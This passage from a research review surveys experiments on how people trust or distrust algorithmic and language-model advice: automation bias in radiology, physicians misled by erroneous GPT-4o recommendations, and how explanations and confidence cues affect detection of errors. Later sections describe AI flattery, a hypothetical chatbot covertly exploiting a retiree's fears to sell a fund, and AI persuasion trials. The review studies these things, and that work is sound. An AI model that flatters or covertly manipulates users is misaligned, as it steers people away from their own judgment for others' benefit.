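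However, experience made people's estimates of the model's average error less accurate. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to miss by 5.1 places on average, and those who had seen both forecasters expected 6.5. The true figure was about 4.4. Even the second group expected the model to be more accurate than themselves, as they put their own average error at 8.3 places. Mistaken estimates of accuracy therefore don't fully explain the aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human.

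### Giving more weight to an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the judge-advisor design and seemed to get the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and advised all of them that it was 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. They told some participants that this number came from an algorithm and the others that it came from people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier guesses.

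The average weight on advice was 0.45 when participants thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The gap was similar when participants forecast songs' chart positions (0.37 and 0.21) and when they predicted how someone would react to a possible romantic partner (0.38 and 0.26). The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the romance experiment, and on average the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

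People still gave the algorithm too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's estimate was based on 314 people's guesses. Participants would have been most accurate if they had adopted the estimate outright, but on average they gave it a weight of 0.34.

In the weight-guessing experiment, the advice was almost perfect, so relying on it more made people more accurate. The experiment could not show whether they would have relied less on a bad estimate from the same source. The algorithms were also numerical, as in the 2015 studies, and participants received a single figure without the fluent explanation a chatbot would add.

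### What reconciles the two results

Logg and colleagues did not show participants how accurate the algorithm had been. In the 2015 studies, participants who also saw no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. The two papers' findings are therefore compatible. People start out willing to use a numerical algorithm and become less willing when they see its mistakes.

Whether people rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% of people chose to have their pay depend on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore confidence in one's own judgment.

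Experts may have more of this confidence. When 70 national security professionals made forecasts, they gave less weight than laypeople to advice from both people and algorithms. With algorithmic advice, they were less accurate than the laypeople. Medical Economics reports that aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

The type of task matters too. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not need to be tailored to an individual. If either condition failed, people preferred humans by 0.50. MIT Sloan gives sales forecasting as an example of a task where people tend to prefer AI. This pattern is also consistent with the 2015 result, because visible mistakes make an algorithm seem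 less capable.

However, the meta-analysis used people's ratings of how capable AI seemed in each context, not measurements of how often it was right. If AI seems good at something it does badly, people will prefer it where they should not.

People can respond to differences in accuracy when told about them. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined data from a 2019 paper that reported a general preference for human medical providers. They found this preference only when the human and the AI had equally good records. When the AI had the better record, people preferred the AI. Their distrust followed the provider's overall accuracy, and they didn't have to work out which diagnoses were wrong.

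In another recent meta-analysis, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations across 440 results from two decades of consumer research. They describe this aversion as changing rapidly, strongly dependent on context, and often an artefact of how researchers study it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which the result depended on the task. People preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated it.

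The experiments also differ in whether they record people's hesitation or their choices. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports that participants took longer to accept algorithmic advice than human advice but agreed with it just as often. Hesitation is perhaps the closest thing to felt distrust in these experiments, and here it did not reduce reliance.

### Automation bias in medicine

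Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which people trust a machine too readily, whether or not it flags a problem. Researchers first described it in aviation and divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission by ordering a biopsy because software marked a harmless shadow, and an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the software didn't mark it. Unease about a machine's output can't easily prevent an error of omission, because the machine has produced nothing to prompt that unease.

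*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured how wrong advice affects breast-cancer screening. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed new AI product. The researchers had invented the product and chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

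The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less in the most experienced group, but still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were all correct at first and had a high error rate afterwards, which could have made the effect larger than it would be in a hospital.

That experiment did not measure the radiologists' accuracy without suggestions, but a study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues included unaided judgments. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians in 13 US states judged nine cases of acute respiratory failure in 2022 and 2023, two of them without AI. McKnight's Senior Living reports that they were right 73.0% of the time unaided. An ordinary image-reading model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately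 biased model lowered it by 11.3. Explanations from the biased model did not significantly reduce that drop.

These imaging systems were not language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that language models make automation bias more likely, because their fluent, assured wording can convey more confidence than their answers deserve. The review found no direct test of this.

### Trials of doctors using language models

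*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

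Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores average all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the second group averaged 84.9% on those three, it averaged about 62% on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the harm to those who read a wrong recommendation was probably greater.

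The trial had no group without AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) did compare physicians with and without a language model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

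So physicians with access to the model benefited little from it. The scores alone can't show whether this was because they distrusted good answers, asked it poor questions, or didn't consult it.

The table puts the results together. The tasks and scoring differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Adviser | No advice | Correct or ordinary advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
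| Mammograms, least experienced readers | Simulated imaging AI | Not measured | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, most experienced readers | Simulated imaging AI | Not measured | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Respiratory failure | Imaging model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Written cases, 2024 trial | Language model | 74% | 76% | Not measured |
| Written cases, 2025 trial | Language model | Not measured | 84.9% | 73.3% (wrong in half the cases) |

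People who gain the most from good advice may also be the least able to reject bad advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. Both findings make sense because a trainee who could recognise every bad suggestion would have much less need for the good ones.

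### Errors that people see and errors that they miss

An error can reduce people's trust in a system only if they notice it. In the 2015 forecasting studies, participants who saw the model's forecasts learned the true answer after each one, so they could not miss its errors. Many people who use AI advice never learn the true answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations with language models, where reliance started high and fell only when people learned the correct answers (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026).

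If a user never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one, the error rate that the user sees is:

apparent error rate = actual error rate × share of errors noticed

Suppose one system gives 10 wrong answers in 100, and its user notices 8 of them. Another system gives 20 wrong answers in 100, but they are more polished, so its user notices only 4. Judging by the errors noticed, the second system seems to make half as many errors as the first, when it actually makes twice as many. The 16 errors its user misses cause no distrust, and may even increase trust, because they look like right answers.

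Even programmers, who quickly find out whether code runs, can miss a security hole in AI-suggested code. The code may pass every test and make them more willing to accept the next suggestion.

Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to use algorithms more when they haven't seen them make mistakes, and presented this as a reason for optimism. That made sense in their experiments, where participants would have earned more by following the model. But when a radiologist receives a wrong suggestion, the danger is that they won't notice the error.

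A single striking mistake could still cause too much distrust, as it perhaps did for the ChatGPT user in the survey by Ryser and colleagues who came to doubt every answer the program had given. The 2015 studies don't directly test this, because participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, most of them inexact. Language models also make different kinds of errors. A forecast that ranks a student 23 places too high out of 100 looks like an ordinary misjudgment, but an invented court case looks absurd, and a lawyer who finds one may reasonably wonder what else the system has invented.

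### Both failures in the same person

One person can trust the same system too much on some tasks and too little on others. A bookkeeper who catches a chatbot in an arithmetic mistake may start redoing all its sums, most of which are right, and still accept its account of employment law because she knows too little to question it. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, finds evidence that people both underuse helpful AI and over-rely on deficient systems.

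Rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones can cancel out in an average. Suppose an AI system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 80 of the 100. The user's acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy, but the user may have accepted 16 wrong answers and rejected 16 right ones, as expected from accepting 80 answers at random. Whenever the two rates match, the two kinds of mistake are equal in number, whether there are 16 of each or none.

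Something similar happened in an experiment by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates to judge the language model DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, and paid them extra for each correct judgment. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. One group of 25 saw the answers without explanations.

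This group judged 57.3% of the answers correct, not far above the true 50%. But only 53.8% of their judgments were right, and guessing would have given 50%. They rejected about 39% of the right answers and accepted about 53% of the wrong ones, which corresponds to a d′ for error of about 0.19.

These percentages combine everyone's judgments, so they do not show how many individuals made both kinds of mistake. But accuracy was so close to chance that the group could have avoided mixing the two kinds only if nearly everyone had either accepted almost all of the answers or rejected almost all of them.

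Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could not solve and made half of the answers wrong. People who know the subject should do better, but users often ask an AI system a question because, like these participants, they don't know the answer. A company that checked only whether its staff accepted about as many answers as the system got right could conclude that their trust was well judged, even if they were accepting answers almost at random.

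## Experiments with language models that give right and wrong answers

When questions have known answers, researchers can compare how people treat a language model's right and wrong replies. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether distrust tracks error, although most measure stated trust or reliance rather than unease.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of the drug labetalol to take for high blood pressure. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg, and a daily maximum of 7,400 mg instead of 2,400 mg.

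After spending at least 30 seconds on the conversation, participants rated how much they would trust the chatbot. Those who had seen a correct answer trusted it very slightly more (a standardised difference of 0.08). When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right and asked again, the difference grew to 1.94.

Suppose we pair people at random, one who saw a correct answer and one who saw a wrong one. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the person who saw the correct answer would be more trusting in 52% of pairs before the reveal and in 91% after it. Participants were quite willing to distrust a chatbot once they knew it had made a mistake, but they could hardly detect the mistake themselves.

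### Repeated conversations, with and without feedback

People might learn to distrust a bad assistant by using it several times, since a single answer gives them little evidence. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments, with hypotheses and analysis plans fixed in advance. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. The questions were so hard that students got only 49% right, about the same as guessing.

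Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

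In the first experiment, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, 95% switched if the assistant had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had never been right. The researchers had picked a fifth question that each student felt very unsure about, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

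So reliance followed the assistant's record, but 61% is a lot for an assistant that had been wrong all four times. The students had noticed its errors. When they rated how often the assistant said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 3.0 for the one that had always been right, 4.6 for the mixed one and 5.6 for the one that had always been wrong. They also rated the always-wrong assistant much less reliable than the accurate one (2.5 compared with 4.1). Despite this stated distrust, most of them still followed its answer when they had no firm answer of their own.

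Students could not tell why the assistant was wrong. They rated how likely its false statements were to be honest errors, and how likely it was that somebody had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the assistant that was always wrong, the two ratings were nearly the same (5.7 and 5.9), although the researchers had instructed it to mislead. Someone who attributes such answers to gaps in the assistant's knowledge may keep trusting it on subjects it seems to know well.

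The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. The assistant's record now made no difference to reliance on the fifth question. Students switched 90% of the time if it had always been right and 89% of the time if it had always been wrong.

Because these two experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues ran a third, in which they randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder by having the assistant always argue for the wrong answer on the fifth question, which was now one that the student had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average).

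| Student's own answer to the fifth question | Feedback on earlier questions | Switched: assistant always right before | Switched: right half the time | Switched: never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Correct and confident | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Correct and confident | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of students, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right, but the difference was not statistically significant.

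In 67% of cases with feedback, a previously accurate assistant talked students out of a correct answer that they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% without feedback. Feedback had taught students how far to trust the assistant, which protected them from an inaccurate assistant but left them more exposed when an accurate one made a mistake. Because their distrust tracked the assistant's past error rate, it couldn't help them spot an error that broke the pattern. People who use a mostly accurate system will encounter such errors.

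Some students in the third experiment got a one-line hint naming the assistant's answer instead of a conversation. Hints persuaded 17% of students, compared with 42% for conversations, but feedback had much the same effect in both groups. With feedback, students followed a previously accurate hint 25% of the time and a previously inaccurate one 6% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 19% and 16%. Students may therefore have simply been learning whether the assistant's answer was a good indicator of the right answer, rather than developing a relationship with the assistant.

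### What people notice in an argument

The kind of help the assistant gave made a difference, as well as feedback. In the early conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback switched to the assistant's answer 81% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, but only 48% of the time when it was wrong. With hints, the rates were 25% and 32%. It seems that an argument for a false answer lets people spot mistakes, such as a step that does not follow, which a bare statement does not let them do.

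This sensitivity depended on how confident people were at the start. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's past record could not explain the result. True claims were only about one percentage point more persuasive than false ones among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, but about 17 points more persuasive among people who were 90% confident. This fits the theory of epistemic vigilance, since people who know little about a subject have little to check a claim against.

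However, confidence is a rough guide to knowledge. When students in these experiments were at least 90% sure of an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time, partly because the researchers had chosen tricky questions. The assistant's behaviour also explains some of the advantage that true claims had over false ones. It gave up its position in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 where it had to defend the truth. When the researchers excluded the conversations where it gave up, the overall advantage of true claims narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), although the link with confidence became stronger.

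Students who resisted a false argument did not later distrust the assistant that had made it. Without feedback, they relied on it as much in the fifth conversation as students whose assistant had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people can be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

Students who rated their expertise in physics, logic or probability more highly were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder. The assistant was also more persuasive when it flattered participants. This association held when the researchers counted only flattery in the assistant's opening message, which makes it less likely that the assistant was just flattering people who were already coming round. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it remains uncertain whether flattery made the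 assistant more persuasive.

### Human advisers

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online (average age 37) and gave some of them another participant as an adviser instead of an AI. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all five conversations, their final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. The gap was larger in first conversations where the participant and adviser disagreed (83% and 50%), before either kind of adviser had a track record.

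People also separated true from false advice somewhat better when it came from a person. On the fifth question, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, while the AI persuaded people 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ for error of about 0.83 for human advice and 0.44 for AI advice, although the difference was not statistically significant.

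The human persuaders were ordinary participants, not experts. The researchers told them which answer to argue for, and in about half of the conversations it differed from the answer they had given themselves. They were least persuasive when defending a false answer that they had rejected earlier. A doctor or a tax adviser who believed in the advice might well do better. But if a general distrust of machines affected reliance much, it would have shown up here, because 94% of the people who had talked to the AI correctly identified it as an AI afterwards.

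Several features of the experiments probably made reliance unusually high. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the questions were puzzles that few people feel strongly about. The assistant argued for answers that the researchers had chosen, whereas most errors in ordinary use are accidental. Three of the four experiments used students at one American university and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The fourth used GPT-5. Five short conversations in one sitting may also be a poor guide to what people learn about an assistant over a year. On the other hand, the instructions warned participants that the assistant might be wrong and told them to think critically, which is more warning than most users get when they need it.

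### What models compute and what users believe

A language model's internal probabilities, which users normally don't see, are often a better guide to its errors than the judgments users form from its words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose. For short answers to trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

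In the main comparison, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues then used AUROC (0.5 is chance) to measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. Here AUROC was applied to people's confidence in the model's answers rather than in their own.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Users' confidence in the model |
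|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users did only slightly better than chance and were badly calibrated. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave many answers a high chance of being right when the models were right only about half the time. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models made more errors than they would on an ordinary set.

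Longer explanations made the miscalibration worse. Steyvers and colleagues showed other participants answers with long explanations, short ones or none. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (0.54) than with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" (0.57).

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose their own answers after seeing the model's, and went along with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, the model was right 39% of the time, compared with about 50% overall, so they were more likely to overrule wrong answers than right ones. Their replacements were right 33% of the time, which is better than the 20% or so they would have got by picking at random from the three remaining options. But they would have scored slightly higher by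 never overruling the model. Distrust of this quality is useful if it leads people to check a textbook rather than substitute their own guess.

Neither trusting chatbots in general nor distrusting them helps people with both right and wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, participants who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was correct and less accurate when it was wrong.

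### Explanations and reasoning traces

If people are this poor at sensing whether an answer is right, designers might add something that makes errors easier to see, most obviously an explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, and others came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

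Palod and colleagues asked participants to judge answers to hard science and mathematics problems. They compared other kinds of explanation with the bare answers described in the previous section. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text that some models write before settling on an answer. Others saw a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer.

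The table puts both experiments together, with d′ for error calculated from the published rates.

| Questions and what came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts: nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| General facts: explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| General facts: sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| General facts: explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |
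| Science problems: nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| Science problems: argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Science problems: reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Science problems: summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 |
| Science problems: arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when the model gave no explanation. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a trial group answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. It also made them more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, whether or not the model was right. Some participants said they rejected answers because the model gave no explanation, so they were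 reacting to brevity rather than to error.

Palod and colleagues similarly call reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuasive but not informative. They conclude that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer helps people tell whether it is right. The results support this less clearly than the researchers suggest. People who saw a full reasoning trace judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments on both sides, and the d′ values are almost equal.

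The main difference between the groups was that readers of the traces accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than readers of the two-sided arguments did. Two-sided arguments would therefore be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. Each group had only 25 people, who made about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so even the gap between a d′ of 0.19 and one of 0.58 could be due to chance.

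### Sources and contradictions

In the experiments with general facts, links to sources were the only addition that lowered agreement with wrong answers while raising agreement with right ones. When answers had no explanation, adding links cut agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73%. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, since Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Invented or irrelevant links, which language models sometimes produce, might not have helped.

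Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but opened none. People who chose to click may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, nearly two-thirds of them answered incorrectly after opening a link to good information.

Links can also reassure people who never read them. Several participants said an answer with sources seemed more credible, and one called missing links "a red flag". That reaction makes sense only if accurate answers include sources more often than inaccurate ones do.

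People also relied less on wrong answers that contradicted themselves. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations happened to do so. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at roughly half. People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time and with the consistent wrong ones 83% of the time.

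This distrust responded to an actual fault in the reasoning, but it was uncommon. Most people accepted a contradiction they could have found with simple arithmetic. None of the correct explanations contradicted themselves, so Kim and colleagues could not test whether a mistake in the explanation would also make people doubt a right answer. It probably would, and in that case contradictions would help people spot wrong answers only because they occur more often in them.

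### Stated uncertainty

Answers can also include a statement of confidence, and people respond to it readily. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people were least confident in answers that opened with "I am not sure", more confident in those that opened with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that opened with "I am sure".

Whether such wording helps people find errors depends on where it comes from. Warren and colleagues added signs of high or low confidence to chatbot answers regardless of whether the answers were right. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence sign at 3.77 and those with a low-confidence sign at 3.62. The effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Participants evidently accepted the sign without checking it against the text, so a low-confidence sign reduces trust in any answer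 it is attached to, whether right or wrong.

Low-confidence wording would not be a drawback if systems used it mainly for wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit of choosing low-, medium- or high-confidence wording according to the model's own probability for each answer. To do this, they kept only the responses in which the wording participants had seen happened to match that rule. Among these, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones significantly better than they had with the models' usual explanations, and were better calibrated.

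However, users' own answers were not correct more often. Users could better tell which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they didn't know the correct ones. The analysis also reused existing responses instead of testing a system with matched wording, so its results are a forecast of how well such a system would work.

Users may also disagree about what a confidence rating means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. That person would not check an answer that another user would consider only likely to be right.

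### Errors of omission

All these cues work on errors that leave some trace in the text. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared errors that leave a trace with errors that don't. They took 400 pictures, each with a short description of a social situation, and had an AI model judge whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and explain its reasoning. They then left some explanations intact and put one kind of fault into each of the others: a missing step or premise, a contradiction, or an invented detail found in neither the picture nor the description.

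Each of the 800 participants saw one case. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Something missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

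Trust tracked error more closely here than in most of the experiments above. It fell by about one point for invented details and by 0.9 for contradictions, but by less than 0.4 for omissions, which participants noticed least and about 60% missed. Park and colleagues also examined unaltered reasoning from six AI models and found that omissions were the most common type of error.

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but has to know what a complete explanation would contain to notice an omission. For example, every sentence in a chatbot's instructions for replacing a light switch can be true even if the instructions leave out turning off the power.

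Confident wording made errors harder to notice. When Park and colleagues rewrote some explanations with phrases such as "without doubt", participants reported fewer errors, but their trust and agreement stayed about the same. A survey that measured only trust would have missed this effect.

Participants had to say whether there was an error before they rated their trust, which probably made them more critical than usual. Moral judgments also differ from factual answers, because people can agree with a verdict for their own reasons and pay little attention to the model's. In this experiment, trust and agreement were strongly correlated (0.82).

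### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

Mistakes in medical advice can do serious harm, and patients usually have trouble spotting them. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on a health website and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI answers for accuracy, and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

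They then showed 96 people without medical training ten questions each, with answers from a doctor or the AI, and did not say which was which. Participants imagined they were the patient.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

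Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers above the low-accuracy ones, but the difference in trust was only 0.2 points, and they were about as willing to follow either. The doctors' answers had the lowest average ratings, though not significantly lower than those of the low-accuracy AI answers. Style may explain part of this, because the doctors had often typed hurried, clipped replies and participants found the AI's answers easier to understand.

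Careful phrasing can also make a poor answer sound responsible. Someone asked whether lung-reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained the usual treatment, while the AI said the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to.

People tend to be warier of medical answers. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted the chatbot less about the drug labetalol than about snake plants or physics. But among those who saw a confidence sign, the gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers was not significantly different for the medical question than for the others. They were more cautious about the medical question, which is reasonable when a mistake could be dangerous, but no better at noticing the dangerous dose.

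Shekar and colleagues' low-accuracy group did not consist only of wrong answers. An answer could be placed in it if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians graded AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source gave the AI's answers lower marks.

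Different people did the two sets of grading, so stricter graders may explain some of the gap. Even so, the experts' own distrust of AI may have lowered the scores that the researchers used to decide which answers deserved distrust. This would have affected the number of answers in the low-accuracy group more than the order in which the physicians ranked them. Participants trusted the lower-ranked answers almost as much as the higher-ranked ones, but fewer of the lower-ranked answers may have been harmful than the "low-accuracy" label suggests.

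## Persuasion and manipulation trials

Most errors in a chatbot's answers are accidents, and nobody benefits when a user misses them, but manipulation usually benefits someone, who therefore has a reason to keep the user at ease. People who can't sense that a medical answer gives the wrong dose might still sense that a chatbot is manipulating them, so distrust could track risk even if it doesn't track error.

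### Manipulation, persuasion and error

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) draws on work in ethics by Robert Noggle, Daniel Susser and others to define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's beliefs, desires or emotions and steers them away from rational thinking. Open persuasion instead appeals to the person's judgment. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes it as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject.

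Suppose a retired bus driver asks whether to move his savings into a certain fund. One chatbot persuades him openly, telling him that the fund's owner pays for the service and explaining why the fund's fees are low. Another has inferred that he is afraid of becoming a burden to his children, and it keeps returning to that fear without mentioning who pays for the service. The second chatbot is manipulating him, even if both give only correct figures.

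An influence can be manipulative without being harmful. For example, a chatbot might covertly steer an overworked user towards getting more sleep.

Few experiments clearly test only persuasion or only manipulation. Researchers often tell a model to argue with facts but also to hide that it is trying to persuade, or they leave it free to make things up.

### Why manipulation may not feel wrong

Choosing messages for their persuasiveness can also favor those that feel comfortable. Suppose a campaign drafts 100 messages, half of which make readers uneasy, and keeps the ten that change the most minds. If uneasy readers are harder to persuade, most of the ten will come from the comfortable half, even if nobody at the campaign considered unease.

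AI writing also tends to sound agreeable. In the main study in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote political paragraphs both with and without AI help. About 10,000 readers, who did not know which paragraphs had AI help, rated the writers on 100-point scales. With AI help, the same people seemed friendlier (by 4.5 points), less angry (3.7), more confident (7.8) and much more informative (23.4).

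Other groups of readers trusted the writers more, and found their arguments more persuasive, when the AI had done more to change the impression the writers made. These writers were not trying to deceive anyone and had approved the text, but a manipulator using the same tools would get the same friendly, assured tone. Readers in the main study rated the emotions they saw in the writer rather than their own, so that study doesn't show directly whether the text put them at ease.

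### AI against expert persuaders

The most demanding test of AI persuasion so far is Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

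The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
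| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

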